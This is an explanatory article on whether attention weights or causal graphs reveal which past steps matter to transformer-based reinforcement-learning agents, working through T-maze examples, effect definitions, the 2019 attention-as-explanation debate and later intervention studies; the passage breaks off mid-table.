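# Whether attention weights or causal graphs show which steps matter to a reinforcement-learning agent

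## Agents that look back over past steps, and what it means for a step to matter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. After each action, its surroundings, called the environment, change and the agent receives a number called the reward. Many agents now choose their actions with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. To choose the next action, the transformer computes an attention weight for each earlier step of the attempt, and people often read these weights as a ranking of the steps by importance. Other researchers fit a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to the agent's behaviour and judge importance from the arrows. Whether either reading is right depends on how the weights and arrows are produced, and on which of at least three meanings of "mattered" is intended.

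### Episodes, policies and memory

A step is one round of observation, action and reward. An episode, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

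$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return.

An agent that observed the complete state of its environment at every step could act optimally without using the past, but in most environments it observes only part of the state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines the policy as a function of the history, which is all observations, actions and rewards so far. A language-model agent's history is mostly text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, an online-shopping task. At each turn, the model reads the instruction, the current web page and the earlier turns, then outputs a search or a click, and the environment returns the next page.

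Earlier reinforcement learning on language models treated one prompt and one response as the entire episode, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. An episode with a single step leaves no credit to divide. The problem of dividing credit returns with agents that search, call tools and revise over dozens of turns.

### Attention, and a claim about credit

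A transformer holds a vector for each item (token) of its input. Attention is the operation that moves information between these vectors, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the form that nearly everyone now uses. From the vector at each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key at every position $j$, which gives one number per position, large when the two vectors align. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. The output $z_i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

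$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

For all positions at once, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. For example, with three positions and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A head's attention map is the table of all its weights.

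A network has many such tables. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side, each with its own matrices, then joined their outputs and projected them back to the original size. Each layer combined these eight heads with a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. They stacked six layers, so a single stack has 48 maps of self-attention. A residual connection around each part of a layer adds the part's input to its output, so information can also pass upward without going through attention. Vaswani and colleagues mention, as a "side benefit", that attention might make models more interpretable, and they report heads whose behaviour seemed to follow the syntax of sentences.

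*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in a stronger form, training a network on fixed collections of recorded episodes. Each step enters the network as three tokens: the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from this step to the end), the state and the action. An episode of $T$ steps becomes a sequence of $3T$ tokens in time order, and the network learns to predict each action from the tokens up to and including the current state. During training, the return-to-go is calculated in hindsight from the rewards the episode produced. In use, the user sets the initial return-to-go to a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward received before the network produces the next action.

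Chen and colleagues suggested that self-attention lets such a model do credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier step contributed to the outcome. Conventional methods pass value estimates backward through the episode a little at a time, whereas an attention layer can connect distant steps directly. Chen and colleagues describe the layer as assigning "credit" by associating states with returns through the similarity of queries and keys.

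The Decision Transformer paper used a test called Key-to-Door, in which the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and gets a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and a conventional method 13.3%. But simply imitating the successful episodes reached 95.1%. Knowing which episodes had succeeded was evidently enough, so the success rate doesn't show that attention assigned the credit. The paper also shows attention weights for one successful episode, which peak near the key and the door. Those weights came from a version of the model that predicted returns as well as actions, and a step can be useful for predicting a return without being useful for choosing an action.

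The term "causal" is confusing here because the Decision Transformer, like most language models, uses a "causal" attention mask that only blocks later positions. The mask sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. The network can still use every earlier token, whether or not that token had any effect on anything.

### Two mazes that separate memory from credit

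Using a past observation and giving credit to a past action are different abilities, and the T-Maze shows the difference precisely. The maze is a corridor that ends in a junction with two arms, one of which holds the goal. A cue near the start shows which arm. In the version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the agent receives four binary numbers. Two identify the rewarded side, but only on the first square, and the other two indicate whether the agent is in the corridor or at the junction. When the agent has to turn, its current observation no longer shows which arm holds the goal.

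In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built two variants of the T-Maze with episodes of $T$ steps. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the cue's square. The best policy moves right $T-1$ times and then turns toward the goal, for a return of 1. Any step on which the agent falls behind schedule brings an immediate penalty of $1/(T-1)$. A policy that uses only the current observation has to guess the final turn and averages a return of 0.5. In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one square to the left of the start, so the agent must first step away from the junction to read it. The detour itself brings no reward or penalty until the final turn.

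Memory and credit assignment can be measured separately. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that gives the same action probabilities as the full history. Credit assignment length is the smallest number $n$ such that the best action now earns strictly more over the next $n$ steps than any worse action. The Passive maze has a memory length of $T$ because the agent needs a cue from $T$ steps earlier, but its credit assignment length is 1 because every wrong move down the corridor affects the reward immediately. In the Active maze, both lengths are $T$. This difference matters in practice, since transformers learned the Passive maze at a length of 1,500 steps but failed the Active maze at 250.

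At the junction in the Active maze, a working agent needs the cue it observed on step 2, but the action that deserves the credit is the move left on step 1, which let it see the cue. An attention head that puts all its weight on the cue identifies the right memory but not the move that made it possible. *MATE* (2026) makes the task harder by adding a false cue at the start of the Active version, which is useless but which an agent could mistake for the real one.

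### Interventions, direct effects and total effects

To say that a step had an effect is to say that something would have been different had the step been different. The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, which Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define as a set of variables, an equation that gives each variable from its direct causes and some noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. The causal graph draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the Passive T-Maze, with $g$ for the side of the goal, $c$ for the cue, $\ell_t$ for the agent's location and $u$ for noise, the model is short:

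$$g := u_g, \quad c := g, \quad a_t := \pi(\text{history}_t, u_t), \quad \ell_{t+1} := \text{move}(\ell_t, a_t)$$

$$r_T := 1 \text{ if the last move enters arm } g, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The policy is one of the equations. The graph has arrows from the goal to the cue, from the cue to the agent's actions, from the actions to the locations, and from the goal and final location to the reward. It omits the small penalties for lateness. The goal is a confounder, or common cause, of the cue and the reward.

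An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces one equation with a chosen value and keeps the others, so their results can change in response. This differs from observing that a variable has some value. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates the difference with a corridor that has a key near one end and a door at the other. A trained agent always collects the key on its way, so in its recorded episodes, being at the door is correlated with having the key and with reward. The correlation between location and key comes only from the agent's usual behavior, so an agent placed at the door by intervention may not have the key.

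Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect as the change in a result when one sets a variable from outside and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change that remains when the variables in between are held fixed. The two can differ greatly, even in the maze. Suppose an agent always follows the cue, and the goal in one episode is up. If the goal is set to "down" and everything responds, the cue changes, the agent turns down, and the reward is still 1, so the total effect is zero. If the goal is set to "down" but the cue and the actions are held fixed, the agent turns up and gets nothing, so the direct effect is a loss of the entire reward. In the first case, the changes in the cue and the actions offset this loss. The cue, by contrast, has a total effect on the reward but no direct effect. If only the cue is changed, the agent turns the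 wrong way and loses the entire reward, but if the actions are also held fixed, the reward stays the same.

The direct effect of a change also depends on how the investigator holds the intermediate variables fixed. Pearl's controlled direct effect fixes them at values the investigator picks, while his natural direct effect keeps them at the values they would have had without the change. In his example, a drug works only alongside aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a full dose.

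In a sequence of decisions, the important intermediaries are the agent's own later actions. If we replace the opening move left in the Active maze with a move right, and the agent then carries on to the junction, it has to guess which way to turn, and its expected final reward drops from 1 to 0.5. If we instead keep all its later actions the same as in the original episode, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, it reaches the junction early, waits there, and makes the same correct turn as before. The opening move therefore has a total effect of half the reward, all of it through the agent's later actions.

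In real tasks, an action can affect the outcome both through agents' later decisions and through the environment. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) represent the environment and policies as one structural causal model and use it to split the effect of a single action between these routes. In a simulated sepsis case, a clinician accepts an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. Under the model, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the recommendation. About 46% of that effect ran through the later decisions of the clinician and AI, and about 54% through the patient's condition. Measuring each route alone and adding the results isn't enough to get these shares, since one route's contribution may depend on whether the other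 is also operating. The calculation also needs assumptions about the noise, because different causal models can fit the same recorded behaviour but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise.

### Three senses of "matters"

A step may matter to the agent's next action. One can test this by changing what the policy receives about that step, keeping the rest of its input fixed, and checking whether the action probabilities change. The test concerns only the policy's equation, which includes the attention computation.

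A step may instead matter to the outcome. Testing this requires changing the step itself, letting the environment and the agent respond until the episode ends, and then comparing returns.

A step may also matter because a later state or reward depends on it under the environment's own rules. A door that opens only with a key depends on the key under any policy, even if the agent never goes near the door. Causal graphs of an environment are meant to capture these dependences, but a graph that includes the policy's equation, like the one for the maze above, mixes them with dependences that come from the agent's policy.

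In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) make a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, explaining its outcomes and explaining predictions of those outcomes, and they criticise earlier work for often conflating them. In their example, a self-driving car follows a road sign at a junction where the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how far it travels.

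The reverse also happens, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who infers importance from an agent's inputs. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies a T-Maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, can remember it, and can observe its own location throughout. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, and reaching the other gives −1. Once trained, an agent can take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. From then on, it can choose the correct goal from its location alone and forget the signal.

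Whether the signal matters depends on whether the question is about the outcome or the last action. The signal is decisive for the outcome, because if it is swapped at the start while the goal stays in place, the agent walks to the wrong end. Given the agent's location, though, the signal doesn't matter for the last action, and an accurate account of what the policy used at that moment would leave it out. Under the environment's rules, the reward depends on the hidden goal, which the signal only indicates, and on where the agent ends up.

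To test whether agents pick up this habit, Suau and colleagues trained some in the ordinary maze and then put ice in the middle, which made them slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent still using the signal could have crossed back. Returns fell sharply, as expected if the agents were going by location. The drop doesn't prove that they relied on location, since a policy may also fail when it meets a combination of signal and location that was rare in training. Under either explanation, the agents were no longer following the signal when they needed it again.

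## What an attention weight can and cannot say, from its arithmetic

Of these three senses, an attention weight bears directly only on the first, since nothing in its formula refers to the rest of the episode or to the environment's rules. Even for the next action, the weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made the other factor explicit by writing a head's output as

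$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A position with a large weight and a tiny $f(x_j)$ adds almost nothing.

### Three steps and one action score

Suppose an agent with one attention head goes up if its action score is positive and down if the score is negative. The score is a weighted sum over three earlier steps. The attention weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the steps' values contribute 0.1, 3.0 and −1.0 before weighting. The score is 0.07 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.57, so the agent goes up.

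An investigator can remove a step in several ways to find out what it did. One is to set the step's contribution to zero and leave the other weights alone. Another is to delete the step and scale up the remaining weights until they sum to 1 again. A third is to keep the step's weight but replace its push with the average push, which here is 0.7. The table gives the change in score, with the new score in brackets.

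| Step | Weight | Push | Contribution set to zero | Step deleted, weights rescaled | Push replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | −0.07 (0.50) | +1.10 (1.67) | +0.42 (0.99) |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | −0.60 (−0.03) | −0.61 (−0.04) | −0.46 (0.11) |
| 3 | 0.10 | −1.0 | +0.10 (0.67) | +0.17 (0.74) | +0.17 (0.74) |

Step 1 holds 70% of the attention but has the smallest effect by the first method. By the second it has the largest, and the order of the effects happens to match the order of the weights. Step 1 pushed the score slightly upward, yet deleting it raises the score further, because two thirds of its weight passes to step 2. Only removing step 2 changes the agent's action, and only under the first two of the three methods. So the ranking of the steps, and even whether any of them was decisive, depends on how a step is removed.

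The deletion effect has an exact formula, which engineers have worked out for a practical reason. A language model stores a key and a value for every earlier token, and on long texts it runs short of memory, so they look for the tokens whose loss would change the output least. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the change from deleting position $j$ as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(z - v_j)$$

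where $z$ is the head's output before the deletion. It follows in one line: the output afterwards is $(z - \alpha_j v_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$, and subtracting $z$ leaves $\Delta_j$. For step 1, this is 0.70/0.30 × (0.57 − 0.1) = 1.10. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use the same expression and conclude that a token is important only if it gets appreciable attention and its value differs from what the head would output anyway.

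Deletion effects are also not additive. Deleting steps 1 and 2 separately changes the score by +1.10 and −0.61, which sum to +0.49. Deleting both leaves only step 3, so the score falls to −1.0, a change of −1.57. Zhang and colleagues show that this interaction makes finding the best set of tokens to discard computationally intractable in general. The interaction matters much less for tokens with small weights. When they checked small sets by brute force, scoring tokens one at a time gave a median disturbance at most 16% above the lowest possible.

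All three methods have limitations. Zeroing a contribution leaves weights that sum to less than 1, which never happened in training. Rescaling the remaining weights mixes the effect of removing one step with the effect of giving the others more weight. If the step itself had been different, its key would usually have changed along with its value, so the weights would have changed too.

### Value vectors and idle attention

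In real networks, the second factor, the length of the transformed vector, often matters. Kobayashi and colleagues measured it in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on separator tokens, which only mark where a passage ends. The transformed vectors of these tokens were short, and they were shortest where the weights were largest (rank correlation −0.69), so the products of weight and length were small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06 and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so a much larger weight usually still gives a larger product.

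Direction matters as well, since a long vector can point against the head's output or at right angles to it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed value and $o_i$ is the output. These numbers sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the example, they are about 12%, 105% and −18% for the three steps.

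They compared this measure with raw attention in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked tokens should harm prediction a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should harm it little. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate and raw attention did worst. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the experimenters removed tokens by zeroing their values, which is close to the quantity the measure calculates. They also left out tokens that receive attention but carry little meaning.

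Such tokens exist partly because softmax weights must sum to 1. Even when no position holds useful information, a head's weights must still total 1, and they often concentrate on one position, called an attention sink, which in language models is commonly the first token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why this can be harmless. A head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors, so if most of the weight falls on very short ones, the layer leaves its input nearly unchanged. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling heads that sent most of their attention to the first token had minimal impact.

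A sink can also serve a function, and the attention map looks the same whether or not it does. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in transformers trained on images. Some sinks had near-zero values and switched a head off, while others had values of ordinary size and broadcast shared information to many positions. For the first kind, setting the sink's value to zero changed the network's final representations very little, but blocking attention to the sink was disruptive. Step 1 in the example behaves similarly, since zeroing its value lowers the output by only 0.07, while deleting the step shifts its large weight to steps with stronger pushes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks in language models actively suppress information, because their values point against those of other tokens.

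### Routes that a single weight leaves out

So far the score has come from one head attending to three separate steps. The residual connection bypasses that head and typically carries the current observation when an agent is choosing an action. If the current observation adds 2.0 to the score in the example, the total becomes 2.57, and removing any single past step can't change the action. The weights are still 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, because they only describe how one head divides its attention, and that head may account for a small part of the decision.

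Earlier layers mix information across positions, so a weight on one position may reflect information from a different step. In the Active T-Maze, the agent reads the cue on step 2. Suppose that a head in the first layer copies the cue into the vector at step 3, and that at the junction a head in the second layer puts all its weight on step 3. The second layer's map then highlights a step on which the agent saw only corridor. Swapping the cue would reverse the turn, even though cutting the second layer's attention to step 2 would change nothing. If later positions are masked, information can be copied only forward in time, so the vector at a recent step may hold information from any step before it.

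Several heads can also read the same step. If one head turns a step into +0.6 and another turns it into −0.6, both maps may show a large weight although the step has no net effect on the score. Duplicated heads can cause the opposite error, making a step that matters look unimportant when only one head is disabled. Suppose two heads each add 0.6 because of the cue, and everything else adds −0.3. Disabling either head leaves a score of 0.3 and the same action, but disabling both gives −0.3 and the other action. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence that this redundancy is common. In one study it covers, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little when researchers removed them one at a time. Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing head, so finding no effect after a single removal is weak evidence that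 the head did nothing.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing debated these problems in 2019, mostly for network designs older than the transformer. The typical model processed a text in both directions with a recurrent network. This produced a vector for each word that could hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors and passed it to a classifier. Papers often displayed the weights as a heat map of the words responsible for the decision.

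In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the heat map is faithful, its ranking should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

For the first, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, and with the effect of leaving out each word. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients, depending on the dataset and class. Agreement with the effect of leaving out words was similarly weak. But when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. On film reviews it rose from 0.37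 to about 0.65. The obvious explanation is that the recurrent network mixes information between positions.

To test the second idea, they shuffled the weights at random and often saw little change in the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with both. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records. For patients whom the model classed as diabetic, a few highly indicative words determined the prediction, and changing the weights changed it.

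Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had changed those vectors. They deleted a vector and rescaled the remaining weights so that the average would not shrink toward zero and give the classifier an unfamiliar kind of input. Deleting the vector with the most attention usually changed the output more than deleting a random one. But across four datasets, neither deletion changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases.

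They then deleted items in order until the decision flipped. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, or by gradient times weight, generally flipped it sooner than ordering by attention. The three-step example, where the gradient is each step's push, shows how this can happen. Deleting by weight starts with step 1, which strengthens the existing choice, and flips the action only at the second deletion. Deleting by gradient, or by gradient times weight, starts with step 2 and flips the action at the first deletion. In models with no network mixing the words beforehand, attention did about as well as gradients or better, though gradient times weight still often needed the fewest deletions.

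Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, after detaching the attention layer from the network it was trained with, and hadn't shown that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

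In their own tests, they first tried a baseline that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets it scored almost as well as learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets were a poor test of whether attention explains anything. Next they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They found such models, but the weights were less extreme than those found separately for each text.

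Finally, they imposed various weights on a simple network that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes task, scored from 0 to 1, the network got 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.503 with the imitating model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original weights had evidently captured which words are informative about diabetes. But which words are informative is a fact about the task, and a model can give weight to an informative word that it barely used for a particular decision.

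Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They agreed that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that researchers who want faithful rankings of inputs use methods built for that purpose, such as those based on gradients.

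The arithmetic also suggests why shuffling the weights changed the outputs so little. If a recurrent network has spread the same information over all positions, every value is close to some common vector $v$, so the output is close to $\sum_j \alpha_j v = v$ whatever the weights are. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this account. It trained recurrent networks to keep their word vectors more distinct, and in those networks shuffling the weights changed the outputs significantly, and deleting words in order of attention flipped decisions sooner.

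### Two mismatches measured in 2026

Recent measurements on transformers show similar gaps. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. The input for each curve was a sequence of 128 numbers, and the model was right about 99% of the time. To measure a position's effect, Konda ran the model on a curve from one class, replaced the internal vector at that position with the one from a curve of the other class, and recorded what fraction of the output difference this restored. Konda averaged the results over 200 pairs of curves.

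Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but received less than 0.01 of the attention. Position 11 received the most attention, 0.101, but had an effect below 0.01. Position 13 was high on both, with 0.095 of the attention and an effect of 0.031. These attention figures come from one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head may have given position 31 more attention. All the effects are also small. Still, that head's map would have been a poor guide to the most important position. The maps were accurate at a coarser level. The class depends mainly on the prime-numbered positions, and 198 of 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models favoured them. Attention heads directly supplied less than 15% of the variation in the output, and most of the rest came from the feed-forward layers, which process the heads' output.

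The second case is a softmax over layers rather than time steps, but the arithmetic is the same. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that replaces the usual residual connections with learned weights for mixing the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. On 200 prompts that asked the model to look up a value by its key, Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the other weights, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

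| Source | Average weight, attention layers | Drop when removed | Average weight, feed-forward layers | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Removing the source with the largest average weight did not cause the largest drop in either kind of layer. In the feed-forward layers, the input embedding had less than half the weight of the current block, but removing it had about five times the effect. Javadov ran the same removals on an ordinary model fitted with fixed mixing weights that ignored the input. In that model, removing the source with the largest weight, 0.84, caused the only large drop, even though the weights reflected no learning. The evidence is limited to one trained model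 of each type and an artificial task on which the main model chose the correct answer out of four only 54% of the time. Where removing a source did no damage, another part of the network may also have compensated for the loss.

### When the weight does equal the effect

When a single head's output goes straight into the action score, zeroing position $j$ changes the score by $\alpha_j |v_j|$, where $v_j$ is its push. The effects are therefore exactly proportional to the weights when all pushes have the same size, and equal to them when that size is 1.

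Under deletion with rescaling, the formula for $\Delta_j$ implies that the effects follow the order of the weights if all values lie equally far from the head's output, and are roughly proportional to the weights if the weights are also small. These conditions can conflict with the ones for zeroing. If all three steps push by +1, zeroing each one lowers the score by exactly its weight, but deleting any one with rescaling changes nothing, because the others still average to 1. The two methods agree when position $j$ pushes by 1 and all the others push by 0, since the score is then $\alpha_j$ and either method lowers it by $\alpha_j$.

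In that last case, a head looks up one fact, and small networks do learn such heads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines two-layer transformers with one head per layer that match nested brackets. Blocking only the attention link to the innermost open bracket made performance collapse, and restoring the attention mechanism was enough to recover it. Each answer in this task depends on a single matching token, which may favour such heads. The last turn in a T-Maze also depends on a single cue, but only tests on trained agents can show whether they learn such heads too.

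An attention weight describes a step as well as a position only if each vector also reaches the head without information from other steps mixed in. This was the case in the word-by-word models of 2019 in which attention agreed better with other measures.

A tiny weight supports a firmer inference than a large one. Only attention moves information between positions, so if a step gets negligible weight in every head and layer, and its values are not unusually large, its content can have had little influence on the action. This inference applies only to the content the step actually had. An agent may give almost no weight to a warning light on fifty steps because the light is off. If the light had been on at one of those steps, the key there would have been different, the head could have given it most of the weight, and the agent might have stopped.

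## Attention maps of trained agents, and experiments that alter the attention

Researchers have often judged which past steps a trained agent uses by inspecting its attention map, and less often by altering the attention and measuring what changes. Most of these studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used agents far smaller than current language-model agents, though small agents are easier to analyze.

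### Maps that the researchers only inspected

In *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Esslinger, Platt and Amato trained a transformer to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, given up to 50 recent observations. In one of their grid worlds, the agent sees only the six squares in front of it. It has to reach whichever of two flags at one end of a hallway matches the colour of a beacon at the other end. In an attention map from one episode, the observation that contained the green beacon received a large weight from every later observation. Esslinger and colleagues concluded that the agent had "correctly learned which observations are important in solving the task".

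The beacon certainly mattered, and the success rate is better evidence of that than the map. An agent that ignores the beacon has to guess between the flags. A comparison agent without memory never exceeded 50% success on any task in the study, while the transformer reached about 75% on this one, so it must have used the beacon's colour in many episodes. The map also suggests that later steps obtained the colour by attending directly to the beacon observation. But the network had two layers of eight heads, so a second-layer head could have read a copy of the colour from some other position. Most steps in the hallway call for the same forward move whatever the colour, so a large weight on the beacon at those steps can't mean that the colour decided the action.

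The figure also omits every weight below 0.2, for legibility. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most five can appear, and a row that shows a single weight of 0.3 leaves out 70% of the attention. The obvious way to test whether the agent relies on the beacon's colour would be to change only that colour in the stored observation and check whether the agent heads for the other flag. Esslinger and colleagues trained several network designs from scratch and compared them, but they did not run this kind of test on a trained agent.

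A second map comes from a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward so that an agent can practise on imagined episodes. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for Atari games and shows its attention during an imagined stretch of the shooting game Assault. Most of the weight fell on the current action and the last three states. Two large rewards further back also received high weights, and Robine and colleagues took this to confirm that the model used past rewards.

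The map comes from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, with an allowance for residual connections, to estimate how much of each input reaches the output. Rollout accounts for mixing between positions but leaves out the value vectors.

Robine and colleagues also retrained the model without reward inputs on three games. Scores dropped considerably in some and stayed about the same in others, where the states and actions were probably enough to make the predictions. Past rewards can therefore be useful to such a model. But retraining can't show whether the original network used those two rewards in Assault, because a network that never receives rewards learns to predict without them. A more direct test would be to change the two rewards in the trained model's input and compare its predictions.

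The transformer in this system doesn't run when the agent plays the real game, and the policy receives only an encoding of the latest four frames. Even a perfect account of the transformer therefore wouldn't identify the steps that led to the agent's actions. Its attention concerns what helps predict the game, which is closer to the question of what depends on what in the environment.

In the third case, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Decision Transformers that control robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The current state contains everything needed to choose the best action (the Markov property), so Wang and colleagues argue that attention should concentrate near the diagonal of the map, where each position attends to its close neighbours. The Decision Transformer's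 weights, averaged over 1,000 steps, were scattered instead.

Wang and colleagues then removed the returns-to-go from the transformer's input and instead used only the latest one to rescale the vector from which the network predicts the action. The attention weights moved closer to the diagonal, and scores rose by roughly 10% overall. They suggested that the redundant return tokens had interfered with the attention, and that scores rose because attention was better allocated.

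Their control experiment counts against this explanation. They tested a version of the original network that couldn't attend to old return tokens at all. Across nine datasets, its scores differed from the original's by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, while the full redesign gained between 0.5 and 31.1. Stopping attention to the old returns therefore achieved little by itself, and most of the gain probably came from the new way of feeding in the latest return. The changes in the attention maps don't match the changes in score well either. Attention moved toward the diagonal in both hopper and HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged robot, but on the medium-quality datasets the score rose by 31.1 points in hopper and by 0.5 in HalfCheetah.

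### Swapping and removing attention in Decision Transformers

Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, examined attention while trying to combine agents trained on different tasks into one network. They used expert recordings of three MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker (a two-legged walking robot), and trained a separate Decision Transformer for each. Each network had three layers with one attention head per layer. To find out which parts were interchangeable, they copied parameters from one network into another.

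Copying the attention parameters of any single layer did little or no damage, whereas copying feed-forward layers did more. The attention parameters of all three layers make up about a third of the transformer's parameters. Copying them all at once between HalfCheetah and Walker caused no loss of return in either direction, but swaps that involved Hopper did some harm.

One explanation is that different tasks teach similar attention. Lawson and Qureshi tested this by replacing the trained attention parameters with random numbers, and then by removing attention so that information passed only through the residual connections. They ran both tests on networks trained on episodes from a medium-quality policy, an expert policy, or a mixture of the two. The table gives normalised scores, where 100 is expert level.

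| Training data | Task | Original | Random attention parameters | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Medium | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Medium | Walker | 75.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Expert | Hopper | 108.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Expert | Walker | 109.4 | 109.7 | 109.8 |
| Medium and expert | HalfCheetah | 88.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
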